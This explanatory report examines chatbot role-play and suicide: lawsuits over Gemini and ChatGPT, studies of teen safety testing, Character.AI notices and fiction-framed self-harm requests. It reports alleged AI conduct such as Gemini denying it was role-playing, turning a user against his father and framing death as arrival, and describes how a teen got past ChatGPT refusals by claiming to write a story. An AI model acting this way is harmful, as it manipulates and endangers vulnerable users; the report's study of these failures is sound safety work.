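Gavalas ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. His father knew of no mental health problems, but Gavalas was estranged from his wife and, Chow reports, faced a domestic violence charge, to which he had pleaded not guilty. In August 2025 he was using Gemini for shopping, writing and travel plans. He also told it about his marriage, and it responded with sympathy. He began speaking to it through Gemini Live, a voice version that responds to the emotion in a user's voice, and remarked that it was "way too real".

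The conversations moved on to whether an AI could be sentient and then became a romance. Gemini called Gavalas its husband and "my king". Accounts differ on who started the fiction. Jargon reports that Gavalas named the chatbot Xia, while according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the complaint alleges that the chatbot began calling itself Xia and claimed to be a fully sentient superintelligence.

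Gavalas asked Gemini whether their conversation was role-play. The lawsuit quotes its reply, which the Miami Herald reprinted: "Is this a 'role playing experience'? No." Chow adds that, according to the complaint, Gemini described his question as a "classic dissociation response". If the quotation is accurate, the reply treated his doubt as a psychological symptom. It was also an unusually easy moment to break character. Developers worry that doing so will annoy users who want to stay in a story, but Gavalas had asked whether he was in one.

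Jargon also found several occasions in the transcripts when Gemini reminded Gavalas that it was a language model engaged in fictional role-play, and others when it tried to end the conversation. The story resumed each time. Daily Citizen's *Man Takes His Life After Forming Romantic Relationship With AI, Lawsuit Alleges*, citing the *Journal*'s analysis, counts at least 12 attempts to interrupt the fantasy. NDTV reports that the same analysis counted more than 4,700 messages in all. Thousands of them were written as though Xia were real, and at least one allegedly denied outright that the story was fiction. That denial is awkward for Google, which has described the conversations as a lengthy fantasy role-play.

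Through September, the story was about bringing Xia into his world. Gavalas came to believe that she was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport, according to the lawsuit as Fortune (2026) describes it. The complaint alleges that Gemini sent him to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that could serve as her body. He went, armed with knives, but no truck came. On October 1 it allegedly sent him back for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code that didn't work. The story explained each failure by saying that someone had compromised the mission or that agents were watching. Gemini also told him not to trust his father, the person best placed to tell him that none of it was true. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, argues that the real addresses made the story more believable, because Gavalas could have realized it was false if a building hadn't existed.

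If Xia could not come to him, he could end their separation only by going to her. Gemini told him that they could be together only if he became a digital being, which the complaint says it called "transference". He repeatedly wrote that he was afraid of dying and worried about what his death would do to his family. Gemini answered that he was not choosing to die but "choosing to arrive".

Setzer supplied the euphemism himself, and the character responded to its innocent meaning. Gavalas instead wrote plainly about death, and the chatbot put his words back into the language of the story. A filter should have had little difficulty recognizing the danger in his messages. Gemini's own language wasn't always veiled either. In the transcripts it called the plan the "true and final death" of the man he was, and it set a countdown to the day he died. A trained layperson would treat a set time for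 a death as an emergency.

According to the complaint, Google's systems raised 38 "sensitive query" flags on his messages about self-harm and violence, but none led Google to restrict his account or intervene. Gemini also referred him to a crisis line. Google says it did so "many times", while Daily Citizen reports seven referrals, one evidently after his death. Earlier on the day of their final conversation, Gemini wrote that there would be no more detours, only the two of them "and the finish line". In that conversation, it told him a couple of times to seek help and gave him a hotline.

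The Gavalas case is therefore more about what followed a warning than about a missed hint. The referral came in Xia's voice, or at least in the same chat window, and the next reply returned to the role of lover. Research on the assistant axis suggests a possible reason. The latest message largely determines how close the next reply is to the ordinary assistant, so a user who answered a referral by continuing the story would probably get a reply that continued it too. Nobody has tested that explanation on these logs. Gavalas believed Xia was real, so he may have seen a hotline number between two declarations of love as another interruption by the outside world.

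Google later redesigned Gemini's help feature so that, once it appears, the option to contact a professional stays visible for the rest of the conversation, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Google also says it trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs. The lasting notice would have kept the number in front of Gavalas, but whether Gemini's replies would have stopped contradicting it depends on the training.

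### Austin Gordon and ChatGPT

Austin Gordon used ChatGPT, a general assistant like Gemini, for more than two years before he died by suicide in October 2025, at 40. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) describes how Gordon began with silly stories and jokes to share with his girlfriend, Megan Jones. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see what it would reply, and it wrote "I appreciate you too." By 2025 it replied "I love you too." In between, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, and the company later acknowledged that model's habit of flattering and agreeing with users. Two replies don't prove that the model caused the change, since Gordon had become far more attached by then.

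His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. According to her complaint, Gordon called the chatbot Juniper, and it called him Seeker and referred to itself several times as his "digital father". After he broke up with Jones, it promised that he could keep talking to it no matter what he did. She also alleges that ChatGPT described death to him as a quiet and peaceful ending and rewrote a picture book from his childhood as a lullaby about dying.

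The story Gordon was told presented death as rest, with no reunion, and no companion company had written the character that told it. The pet names and the parental role seem to have developed in conversation, much as Xia did. A rule that covered only romantic characters, or only companion apps, would not have covered his case.

### Where the ending comes from

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texas graduate, died in July 2025 after a long conversation with ChatGPT. His family's complaint quotes a message telling him that he had not vanished but "arrived". Less than three months later, Gemini allegedly used the same verb with Gavalas. Two companies trained these models separately, so the most likely common source is the human writing both learned from, including fiction, songs and sermons that describe death as an arrival. Plaintiffs' lawyers also look for striking lines, which makes a coincidental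 match easier to find.

Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, explain such passages as storytelling. The three University of Bergen scholars read long chatbot conversations closely, as critics read novels. They found what they call affirmative narration, in which the story moves forward by affirming the user. The chatbot first becomes a character whose judgment the user trusts. It then draws on masterplots, story templates so familiar that a few words can evoke them, and casts the user in a leading role. The role often separates the user from other people, since a misunderstood hero with one loyal friend has little reason to turn to parents or colleagues.

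They compare this with improvised theater, where actors follow a "yes, and" rule of accepting whatever a partner offers and adding to it. In their account, chatbots follow something closer to "yes, and yes", while good improvisers also create tension and resist each other.

Their example of one plot replacing another is the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who came to believe in 2025 that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with ChatGPT. When he doubted it because he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT compared him to self-taught inventors. When he wanted practical proof, it told him that the discovery could break encryption and that he must warn people. When the authorities didn't respond, it told him that a security agency was probably watching him. The errands in the Gavalas complaint follow the same pattern, with each setback leading to the next part of the story.

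Such plots have no natural conclusion. The Bergen scholars argue that they can end only when the conversation ends, which in the worst cases happens through the user's death. In the excerpts from the chats of Shamblin and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, they find a story in which a brave and lonely struggle is rewarded with a beautiful death. They believe this arc was latent in ChatGPT's training data.

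Roine and colleagues' interpretation rests on transcript excerpts that come mostly from legal complaints, and they acknowledge that lawyers picked the excerpts to support a case. They chose not to examine how the models work, so their claim that companies' pursuit of engagement taught chatbots to use masterplots remains a hypothesis. A close reading can show that a reply fits a familiar story, but not how often the same model would have replied differently. They also don't analyze the Setzer or Gavalas chats, which only partly fit "yes, and yes". The character Setzer talked to objected to his suicidal thoughts, and in the Gavalas chats Gemini contradicted its own story a dozen times.

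After weeks of romance between a user and a character in different worlds, the text that the model has to continue contains few ways for the lovers to meet. If the user suggests death as the way, a tender reply is plausible because it fits the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* and its many imitations. To the user, that reply comes from the person they hope to reach by dying. They must then weigh a friend's advice or a hotline number against the beloved's consent. Testers have received such consent in conversations where no one's life was at risk. A Nomi companion encouraged one tester to join it in an afterlife, and the psychiatrist Andrew Clark received similar welcomes while posing as troubled teenagers.

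A sudden change of subject sometimes ends the role-play. Roine and colleagues recall that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Changing to other personal topics didn't stop it, but it went back to being a search engine when he asked for help buying a rake. Lu's team saw something similar after a run of how-to questions. A user who hopes to be with the character forever has no reason to ask for help with an unrelated task, so the service has to interrupt.

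### Hints without a romance

A love story gives a hint about death an innocent meaning. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested general chatbots and found that they often missed hints even without a love story.

Twelve US clinicians helped build the test. They wrote 106 situations involving a teenager aged 13 to 17, each with an opening message, facts that the teenager might reveal later and the help available. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot asked about something hidden, offered outside help or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as accepting or declining help. This produced 983 versions of the situations and 32,555 conversations across 18 chatbots. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded each conversation against 22 criteria.

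The researchers ran everything twice, once without a system prompt and once with one written for teenage users. The prompt gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, explain that it wasn't human and avoid romantic role-play. It also told the chatbot to direct teenagers in immediate danger to crisis support.

One criterion was whether the chatbot recognized signs of suicide risk when the teenager had not mentioned suicide. Without the prompt, chatbots failed this criterion in 225 of the 435 cases where it applied, or 52%. The failure rate was also 52% with the prompt.

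| Criterion | Failures without the teen prompt | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |
| Discouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Avoiding a romantic or sexual relationship | 26% | 5% |
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

The prompt worked best where it named a behavior to avoid. Recognizing a hint requires inference, and telling a chatbot to care more about safety did not make it better at this. The large drop in romantic failures may still make talk of reunion less dangerous, since a chatbot that never plays the user's lover has no shared home to invite the user to. But it would be just as likely to miss the hint.

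A chatbot counted as failing a situation if it failed in any of the copied conversations, so the 52% is higher than the chance of failure in a single conversation. The grader agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgments, but most of those were about whether a criterion applied. On the smaller set where both had graded a reply, agreement was moderate. The teenagers were simulated, and the chatbots had no companion persona. How often a chatbot would miss the same hints during a romantic role-play remains unmeasured, though the role-play is an added reason it might miss them.

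Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they wrote before replying, so Mock and colleagues could examine how the models handled the hints. In 1% of cases at the opening turn, the reasoning left out a detail that clinicians considered important, and in 30% it mentioned the detail without connecting it to any risk. Full disclosure helped, and the models then treated the detail as a safety concern in their reasoning 89% of the time. When the models missed the risk, they had usually repeated the hint without drawing the conclusion.

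When a chatbot recognized a risk in its reasoning but didn't plan every step the situation called for, its reply failed 58% of the time, not much lower than the 66% when it noticed no risk. When it planned every step, 14% of replies failed. When a chatbot noticed a risk and deliberately skipped or delayed a step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused help. Grok 4.7 recognized that one teenager was still thinking about self-harm and chose not to ask about it.

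It is ordinary for a teenager to refuse help or press for an answer, and both made the chatbots fail more often. Without the teen prompt, pushing back against a limit raised failures by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 on mental health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice. With the prompt, the increases were 4.0, 9.9 and 7.7 points. Declining outside help raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 points without the prompt and by 1.6 with it. Suicide risk is not among the largest increases that Mock and colleagues list for pushback, so these figures don't show whether a chatbot would ask about suicide again after a teenager brushed off the question.

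One of their conversations shows how such pressure can create a romance where there was none. A simulated 14-year-old who had talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for ten months asked it to say that it loved them. The model, which did best as a companion in *CompanionSafe*, had no persona or teen prompt here. It declined, explained that it had no feelings and suggested telling someone trustworthy about the nightly chats. When asked to pretend, it said the words in a voice it labeled fictional. The teenager kept asking for the sentence without the label, and after several more refusals the model wrote "I love you." It had written the words three times by the time it apologized for blurring the boundary.

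## How users and platforms come to treat the conversation as fiction

The simulated teenager in that test wanted to hear "I love you" without the fictional label. On Character.AI, every chat displays a notice that the character is not real. The notice is a disclaimer, but it also supports the company's description of itself as an "AI entertainment company", which invites comparison with games and novels rather than with counseling. Many users hardly need the notice because they know they are playing. Some gradually come to experience the story as a real relationship, even with the notice still on screen.

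### The wording of Character.AI's notices

Until late 2024, Character.AI's disclaimer was a short line saying that everything characters say is made up. Megan Garcia, in her suit over Sewell Setzer's death, argued that this small warning was neither reasonable nor effective, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. When news of the suit broke in October 2024, the company promised a revised disclaimer on every chat and a notification after an hour-long session (Roth, 2024, *Character.AI and Google sued after chatbot-obsessed teen’s death*). In the same update, it described its aim as a space that is "engaging, immersive, and safe", according to Futurism. Reminding users that nobody is there works against immersion, so these promises are hard to keep together.

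By December 2024 Character.AI had put a longer notice on every character, with an extra warning on those described as a "therapist" or "doctor" that they could not give professional advice. In July 2026 it added a summer-themed chat feature with its own notice that responses are fictional, according to ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service* (2026), part of an archive of changes to companies' terms. The general notice recorded there describes the character as "an A.I. chatbot and not a real person", tells users to "treat everything it says as fiction", and warns them not to rely on it for facts or advice.

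The newer wording is better because it rules out a human employee typing the character's lines, which some users suspect is happening. "Made up" would still be true in that case. But a user can accept that the character is an AI and still believe, as Jonathan Gavalas did of Gemini, that the AI is conscious and in love with him. The notice doesn't address that belief, and Character.AI's slogan, "AI that feels alive", as quoted by Australia's eSafety Commissioner, encourages it.

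Some characters also contradict the notice. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) warned that Character.AI's characters may claim to be real despite the disclaimers. *The Verge*'s article *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* pictured a character named "Therapist" with the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioral therapy), beside a warning that it was not a real person or a licensed professional. In a complaint about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's platform, Consumer Federation of America (2025) quoted one assuring a user that "of course everything you say to me is confidential", although both companies' terms allow them to use chats for purposes such as product development and marketing. Roth reports that Setzer had talked to characters called "Therapist" and "Are You Feeling Lonely", and his mother's complaint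 alleges that one posed as a licensed therapist.

For the company, a character's claim to hold a license doesn't contradict the label, because the claim is part of the fiction too. Someone looking for help has to decide whether to believe the claim or the label, and the label doesn't help them tell which of the character's statements are true. Its instruction to treat everything as fiction also applies when the character urges them to call a crisis line.

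### Whether a notice changes what people believe

No published experiment seems to have compared Character.AI users who saw the notice with users who did not. The nearest evidence is a survey of 13- to 18-year-olds' general beliefs, described in Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026). In it, 56% believed that AI systems used for companionship can think or understand, but 77% said it was false that these systems can feel. Most respondents therefore already accepted part of what such a notice would teach them, though nearly a quarter did not reject the idea that a companion has feelings. The survey can't show whether notices influenced these beliefs.

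In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents read two imaginary conversations between a chatbot and a student whose ideas others had ignored, then rated how much they trusted and liked each chatbot. One chatbot replied like a friend ("That's super brave of you!"), while the other said that AI doesn't experience feelings and responded more coolly to the problem. The friendly version appealed especially to adolescents who were socially and emotionally vulnerable.

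The two chatbots differed in warmth as well as candor, so the preference may have had little to do with the reminder. Reading a short script is also very different from months of conversation. Still, the result suggests that the people who most need a reminder are also the most drawn to a chatbot that doesn't give one. Reminders may also carry risks, according to work cited by Deng and colleagues.

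### Young people who know they are playing

Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied what young people write to each other about Character.AI on its official Discord server. They counted ages and other details in 4,172 self-introductions and analyzed 148 posts by users who said they were under 18, mostly from December 2024 to March 2025. Half of those who introduced themselves gave an age between 13 and 17, and about a third gave no age. Among the under-18s, 59% said they had created at least one character.

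Many of them described the service as a place to write. One teenager's plot about a "half-blood cursed spirit" grew to the length of three books, and others took ideas from their chats to Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction. They tended to change characters along with the shows they were watching, unlike the users in the lawsuits, who stayed attached to a single character for months. Some kept "comfort bots" for exam nerves, periods or a break-up. One user who had been feeling down wrote that a character had comforted them and told them to talk to a friend at school, which suggests that a character can direct someone to a real person without leaving the story.

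Much of the play was intentionally dark. Users sought out "angsty" characters because they wanted to cry or, as one put it, to "get out my anger". Another complained that villains "suddenly have morals" and refuse to murder anyone. The researchers compare such play to that of *The Sims* players who deliberately make their characters miserable. They report that filters also blocked slapstick punches and a dragon's attack on a village. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s ended this kind of play along with the dangerous kind, a loss the same researchers describe in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026).

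The posts show what young people enjoy but are a poor source on crises. Blake and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could verify ages, that they saw no chats, and that people talking to their peers may prefer funny stories to painful ones. Even so, 13% of the introductions mentioned mental health. One user invented characters with mental health problems and added, "I tend to project on my personas". On Character.AI, "persona" also refers to the role the user plays, which the user can give a name and description. Blake and colleagues point out that Setzer used this feature, so he was talking to the *Game of Thrones* character as a character himself. In such a chat, a sentence about wanting to die may express the feelings of the invented person, the user or both, and the text would look the same in each case.

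### Out-of-character notes

People who role-play with each other in writing have conventions for separating the story from what they say as themselves. A player usually puts a character's speech in quotation marks and the narration in italics, and Character.AI's users do the same. To speak as themselves, players add an "out of character" note, often by typing "OOC" or putting the words in double parentheses, to say, for example, that they have to go to bed or that a scene is upsetting them. The partner then answers as a person, and the two can change the story or stop.

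An out-of-character note works between human role-players because there is a player behind each character. With a chatbot there is no second player, and the note is just more text for the model to continue. A model with strong safety training may answer as an assistant. Another may answer in the character's voice or treat the note as a joke within the scene.

A distressed user may also have reasons not to write an out-of-character note. A newcomer may never have learned the convention. Someone who regards the character as a real partner is already speaking as themselves and has no role to step out of. Others want comfort from this particular character and may expect a note to bring a hotline number instead. A line in a story can also be taken back, so a teenager can give their own despair to an invented soldier and see how somebody reacts without admitting that the despair is theirs. A missing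 note is therefore very weak evidence that a message about suicide is part of the story.

### Two weeks with adult role-players

For *Beyond Her*, Deng and colleagues studied adults in Australia who already used companion apps, starting with interviews of about an hour each with 16 people. Several had turned to a character when depressed, lonely or anxious, and some chose one to match their mood. Some said the chats had a lasting calming effect and helped them organize their thoughts. One felt comforted during a chat but then realized he would rather talk to the character than to people, "and that realization feels bad".

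Participants explained risky exchanges mainly by the setting. The chats felt private, and the characters didn't judge and seldom refused. Participants had also picked a character for its traits, so harsh or sexual replies seemed to be part of what they had chosen. A man who repeatedly started sexual conversations said that "the system can give you anything" and that he had to be "very careful" not to escalate. He saw restraint as his own responsibility. A woman who wanted to vent to a harsh character found that its increasingly toxic replies fed her anger, stayed in her head afterwards and made her blunter with real people.

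Others had not wanted the content. One man said characters became sexual when he wasn't looking for that. Another felt uncomfortable with a character and attributed this to being new and not knowing what to expect. The fictional frame makes that explanation easy to accept because it makes a fault in the product look like the user's misreading of a character.

In the second study, 102 people used the researchers' imitation of Character.AI for about ten minutes a day for a week, then stopped for a week. The imitation's characters were modeled on 500 of the most popular ones on Character.AI. Participants rated their mood with emoji three times on each day of use. At the start and after each week, they filled in the PHQ-8, a standard eight-question survey of depression symptoms. The researchers sorted them into four groups by their initial scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

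| Group | People | Depression score after the week of use | Change in the week without | Change over both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (low on all three) | 57 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Anxiety-Dominant (high anxiety, low depression) | 12 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Mild Distress (high loneliness and anxiety, moderate depression) | 10 | Fell | Reported rise | Fell |
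| Comorbid Risk (high on all three) | 23 | Fell | No clear change | Fell |

Mood usually improved within a day's session, although the improvement in the Anxiety-Dominant group was too small to distinguish from chance. That group's mood declined over the first six days, but the researchers tested dozens of date ranges, so a few would look significant by luck.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the companions brought short-term relief while masking longer-term deterioration. The evidence for relief is better than that for deterioration, which rests largely on the rise in the Mild Distress group after use ended. They report Z = 1.05 and p = 0.040 for that rise, but at least one of these figures must be wrong, because a Z of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, well within chance. Over the full two weeks, depression scores fell in both of the more distressed groups. This fall can't be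 attributed to the chatbots, because the study had no comparison group and people who score high on one day tend to score lower later.

Mentor and supportive friend characters improved mood in all four groups. Romantic companions were associated with a slight drop in mood in the Comorbid Risk group, but it was not significant at the usual threshold. The drop is consistent with the cases of Setzer and Gavalas but much too weak to explain them.

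The researchers also ran all 17,305 exchanges through OpenAI's moderation tool and checked the flagged ones themselves. Dark content was a poor sign of distress, since the tool flagged 24% of exchanges in the Healthy group, mostly for violence and harassment, compared with between 6% and 11% in the other groups. Self-harm was rarer, appearing in 70 exchanges overall. It made up 0.65% of exchanges in the Comorbid Risk group and 0.39% in the Healthy group.

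In one of those 70, a member of the Comorbid Risk group asked Walter White, the drug maker from the television series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison. The character chose death and gave his reasons. The answer suits him, and a fan of the show might well ask the question, but so might someone weighing a similar decision. Deng and colleagues say the system could not reliably distinguish between these users. Characters generally refused sexual and hateful requests while staying in role, but usually went along with talk of self-harm.

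The researchers excluded people with a current serious mental health condition or an earlier diagnosis, as well as people in psychiatric treatment. This was a sensible precaution, and a clinical psychologist advised the team, but it ruled out many of the people most likely to disclose a crisis. The PHQ-8 also omits the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death and self-harm. The study therefore can't show whether role-play makes suicidal thoughts better or worse.

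### Who has to know that it is a story

People who defend dark role-play argue that adults may explore death, cruelty and despair in fiction, as they do in novels and games. Character.AI has made a version of this argument in court, likening its chatbots to other media. Results for the Healthy group in *Beyond Her* give the argument some support. The moderation tool flagged about a quarter of the group's exchanges, but its depression scores hardly changed, so a service that stepped in at every flag would mostly interrupt people who were fine. Automated filters already make this mistake. Blake and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anthropic's classifiers often labeled *Dungeons & Dragons* role-play as harmful.

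Critics reply that a shared fiction needs two parties who both know it is one. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) said that the company had designed its chatbots "to seem human, to gain trust". A novel can be as dark as any chat, but it doesn't answer when a reader starts talking about their own death. An improvising actor can answer, and would notice if a partner's distress became real. A chatbot may keep playing after the user has lost track of the fiction, leaving nobody in the conversation who recognizes it as fiction. It may also deny that there is a story, as Gemini allegedly did when Gavalas asked.

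These positions are partly compatible, because the first concerns what a story may contain and the second concerns whether the user still knows it is a story. An adult can write about suicide with a chatbot for months and know throughout that it is fiction. The positions disagree over who must notice when a user loses track of this. Character.AI leaves the job to users by telling them in a notice to treat everything as fiction. Someone who has stopped doing so is poorly able to follow that instruction, and the company is the only other party that can see the chat. But no reliable test exists for when a user stops playing and becomes serious. Blake and colleagues list this as an open problem, since young people may switch between the two within a single conversation.

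## Self-harm information requested as fiction or creative writing

Not knowing whether a user is role-playing is more dangerous when the user asks for information about self-harm. A novelist writing a chapter about a suicide and a person planning one can ask a chatbot for the same realistic detail, and both can say it is for a story. If the chatbot decides by the stated purpose, it will answer both or refuse both.

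When a user says a request is for fiction, the chatbot still needs to judge whether they may be in danger. The stated purpose is weak evidence that they are safe, because anyone can give one and the chatbot can't check it. Even a true one reveals little, since people at risk write fiction too, sometimes about what they are going through. On a companion app, the user may not have to give a purpose at all, because the whole chat is already a story. For example, a Nomi companion encouraged suicide within a plot that a tester had made up.

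### The conversations in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, according to his family's *First Amended Complaint*. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" him in planning his death, according to *From homework help to suicide planning* (2025), a statement from the plaintiffs' side by Tech Justice Law Project. OpenAI denies liability.

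Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025), citing *The New York Times*, reports that ChatGPT suggested a help line to Raine "again and again", but that he got past its safeguards by telling it he was writing a story. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, ChatGPT itself had suggested writing as a purpose it would accept. Chatbots often soften a refusal by naming something similar they could help with, which is harmless on most subjects. In this case, doing so would have shown a boy at risk which explanation would change the answer, and the chatbot then accepted that explanation from him.

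The same account contained strong evidence against treating the request as fiction. eWeek reports that by November 2024, Raine had told ChatGPT that he felt emotionally numb and saw no meaning in life. He asked about methods in January and had disclosed an attempt by March. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* describes further allegations that the chatbot disregarded his earlier attempts and discouraged him from confiding in adults.

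The model may not have received all of that history when Raine mentioned a story, because the software seldom passes on months of chat in full. The model's repeated referrals suggest that it recognized the danger at least some of the time, which points to a problem with training as well as memory.

### How a new purpose defeats a refusal

In *For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!*, Schoene and Canca (2025) tested how models respond to a user who has disclosed suicidal intent. Many of the models first directed the user toward help, then answered once the user gave a different purpose for asking, even though the user had never taken back the disclosure.

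One likely reason is that the most plausible continuation of a request for a story is a scene, and realistic fiction is full of detail. Safety training has to outweigh that tendency, and it may do so crudely. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested how eight models responded to disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and examined the internal activity of six of them. Their analysis suggests that the same direction in a model's activations may make it refuse both harmful requests and engagement with a suicidal person. If so, anything that makes a request look legitimate could switch off the refusal and leave no concern for the user. This last point is an inference, since the study tested disclosures and not stories.

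When Goel and colleagues told models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts, or directly suppressed refusal, the models engaged more, but their replies did not reliably become less risky and may have become riskier. Training therefore has to teach a model how to talk with someone at risk, as well as when to decline.

### Theme and operational detail

A model can better judge a request for fiction about self-harm by separating theme from operational detail in the text it would produce. Theme is what a suicide means to the people in the story, including the despair, the warning signs others miss and the grief afterwards. Operational detail is anything a reader could act on, such as a means, how to obtain it or how to keep others from intervening, and it is just as usable when a character speaks it.

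Some invented numbers show why a fictional purpose can matter for theme but not for operational detail. Let p be the chance that the user is at serious risk, B the benefit of an answer to a user who isn't, and H the harm to a user who is. Answering does more good than harm when

(1 − p) × B > p × H

Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for help with such a story is at serious risk. Exact detail adds very little to a story and could contribute to a death, so let the harm H be 10,000 times the benefit B. The expected harm is then about ten times the expected benefit, and the model should leave the detail out. For a chapter about grief, let H be only 20 times B. The expected benefit is then about 50 times the expected harm, and the model should write the chapter. If the user disclosed an attempt last month, the probability p that they are at serious risk might be one in five. The expected harm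 of the same chapter would then be five times the expected benefit, so the model should find out how the user is before writing anything.

With these numbers, saying that a request is for fiction would justify giving the detail only if it lowered the risk below about one in 10,000. It can't lower the risk that much, because anyone can say it.

Suppose a user wants a realistic chapter in which a man named Tomas dies by suicide. The model can begin some weeks earlier, with Tomas taking longer each time to answer his sister's messages and insisting that he is only tired. It can show how narrow his thinking has become by describing a friend who keeps saving him a seat without Tomas noticing. The chapter breaks off before the death and resumes with his sister at his kitchen table, angry with him and with herself. Later she meets a neighbor who once felt as he did, told someone and is still alive.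 The chapter leaves out how Tomas died because the reader doesn't need to know. If the user asks for the method, the model can reply that it leaves this out of every story, without naming an exception, and continue the scene.

Now suppose the same user disclosed an attempt three weeks earlier. The model should stop working on the chapter, mention the earlier message and ask plainly whether the user is thinking about suicide now. The user may answer that it is only a story, which may well be true. The model can then return to discussing Tomas and his sister, but it still shouldn't provide operational detail, because one reassurance doesn't outweigh a recent attempt.

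The Raine complaint also shows where the distinction between theme and detail runs out. According to 404 Media, his parents allege that ChatGPT helped him write the first draft of a suicide note. Such a note need not contain anything operational, and a character's farewell may look exactly like a user's own. For that kind of writing the model has to rely on the rest of the conversation. A reasonable set of defaults would be:

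| What the user wants written | No sign of risk | Earlier disclosure in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Despair, warning signs, grief, recovery | Write it, without presenting death as a relief | Ask about the user first, offer a referral, and write only if the user seems safe |
| A character's farewell | Keep it brief and part of a larger story | Don't write it, and ask whether the user is safe now |
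| Anything a reader could act on | Leave it out and continue the scene | Leave it out and treat the request as a possible sign of planning |

### How newer models use earlier disclosures

In May 2026 OpenAI announced training meant to address this weakness. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rate, so it's unclear how many failures remain.

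To address risk that builds up over separate conversations, a model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT can consult later when there is a serious concern. The notes improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. Raine's account seems to have needed this kind of memory. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could attribute a fictional character's despair to the novelist writing the story.

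Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports success rates for models from late 2025 on single test messages, which it sorts into clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clearly concerning messages and refused 0.075% of the benign ones. Anthropic counts fiction as ambiguous and gives no score for that group, so neither figure measures how the model treats a novelist or someone posing as one.

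Longer tests come closer to the problem:

| Model | Appropriate in conversations of several turns | Appropriate when continuing a real, older conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 91% |

The last column is more informative about stories. Anthropic took conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared, some of which older Claude models had handled badly, and had newer models continue them. The new model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. A model that has already accepted a fictional purpose is in a similar position, and the rise from 36% to 91% suggests that training can teach it to change course. But Anthropic wrote and graded these tests itself, and neither company's results isolate requests framed as fiction. No public test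 has measured how often fictional framing still works on current models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

In September 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote on the company's blog that if an adult wants ChatGPT's help with a fictional story depicting a suicide, "the model should help with that request". A commentary published by TribLive quotes the post and disputes it, partly because its author doubts that the promised age restrictions will keep young users out.

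OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of October 27, 2025), a public document on how its models should behave, ranks rules by authority. Neither users nor app developers can override those at the top, or "root", level. One root rule forbids encouraging or enabling self-harm and requires a supportive, safety-oriented reply whenever context strongly suggests a credible risk, even if the user hasn't stated any intent. Another bars detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people, whatever the context. The document permits gore in artistic contexts, so under these rules an artistic purpose can change how graphic a scene is but can't make such instructions acceptable.

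The Model Spec allows limited work on text the user supplies, such as translating it or correcting its grammar, so a novelist can have a dark chapter proofread. The model may not fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details, and the rule against enabling self-harm still applies.

OpenAI's rules for illegal activities also say that the model should never ask about a user's intent to decide whether to comply. The same caution makes sense for suicide, because users can learn from a question about purpose which answer works. Asking whether the user is safe doesn't create this problem, provided that no answer leads the model to give information it would otherwise withhold.

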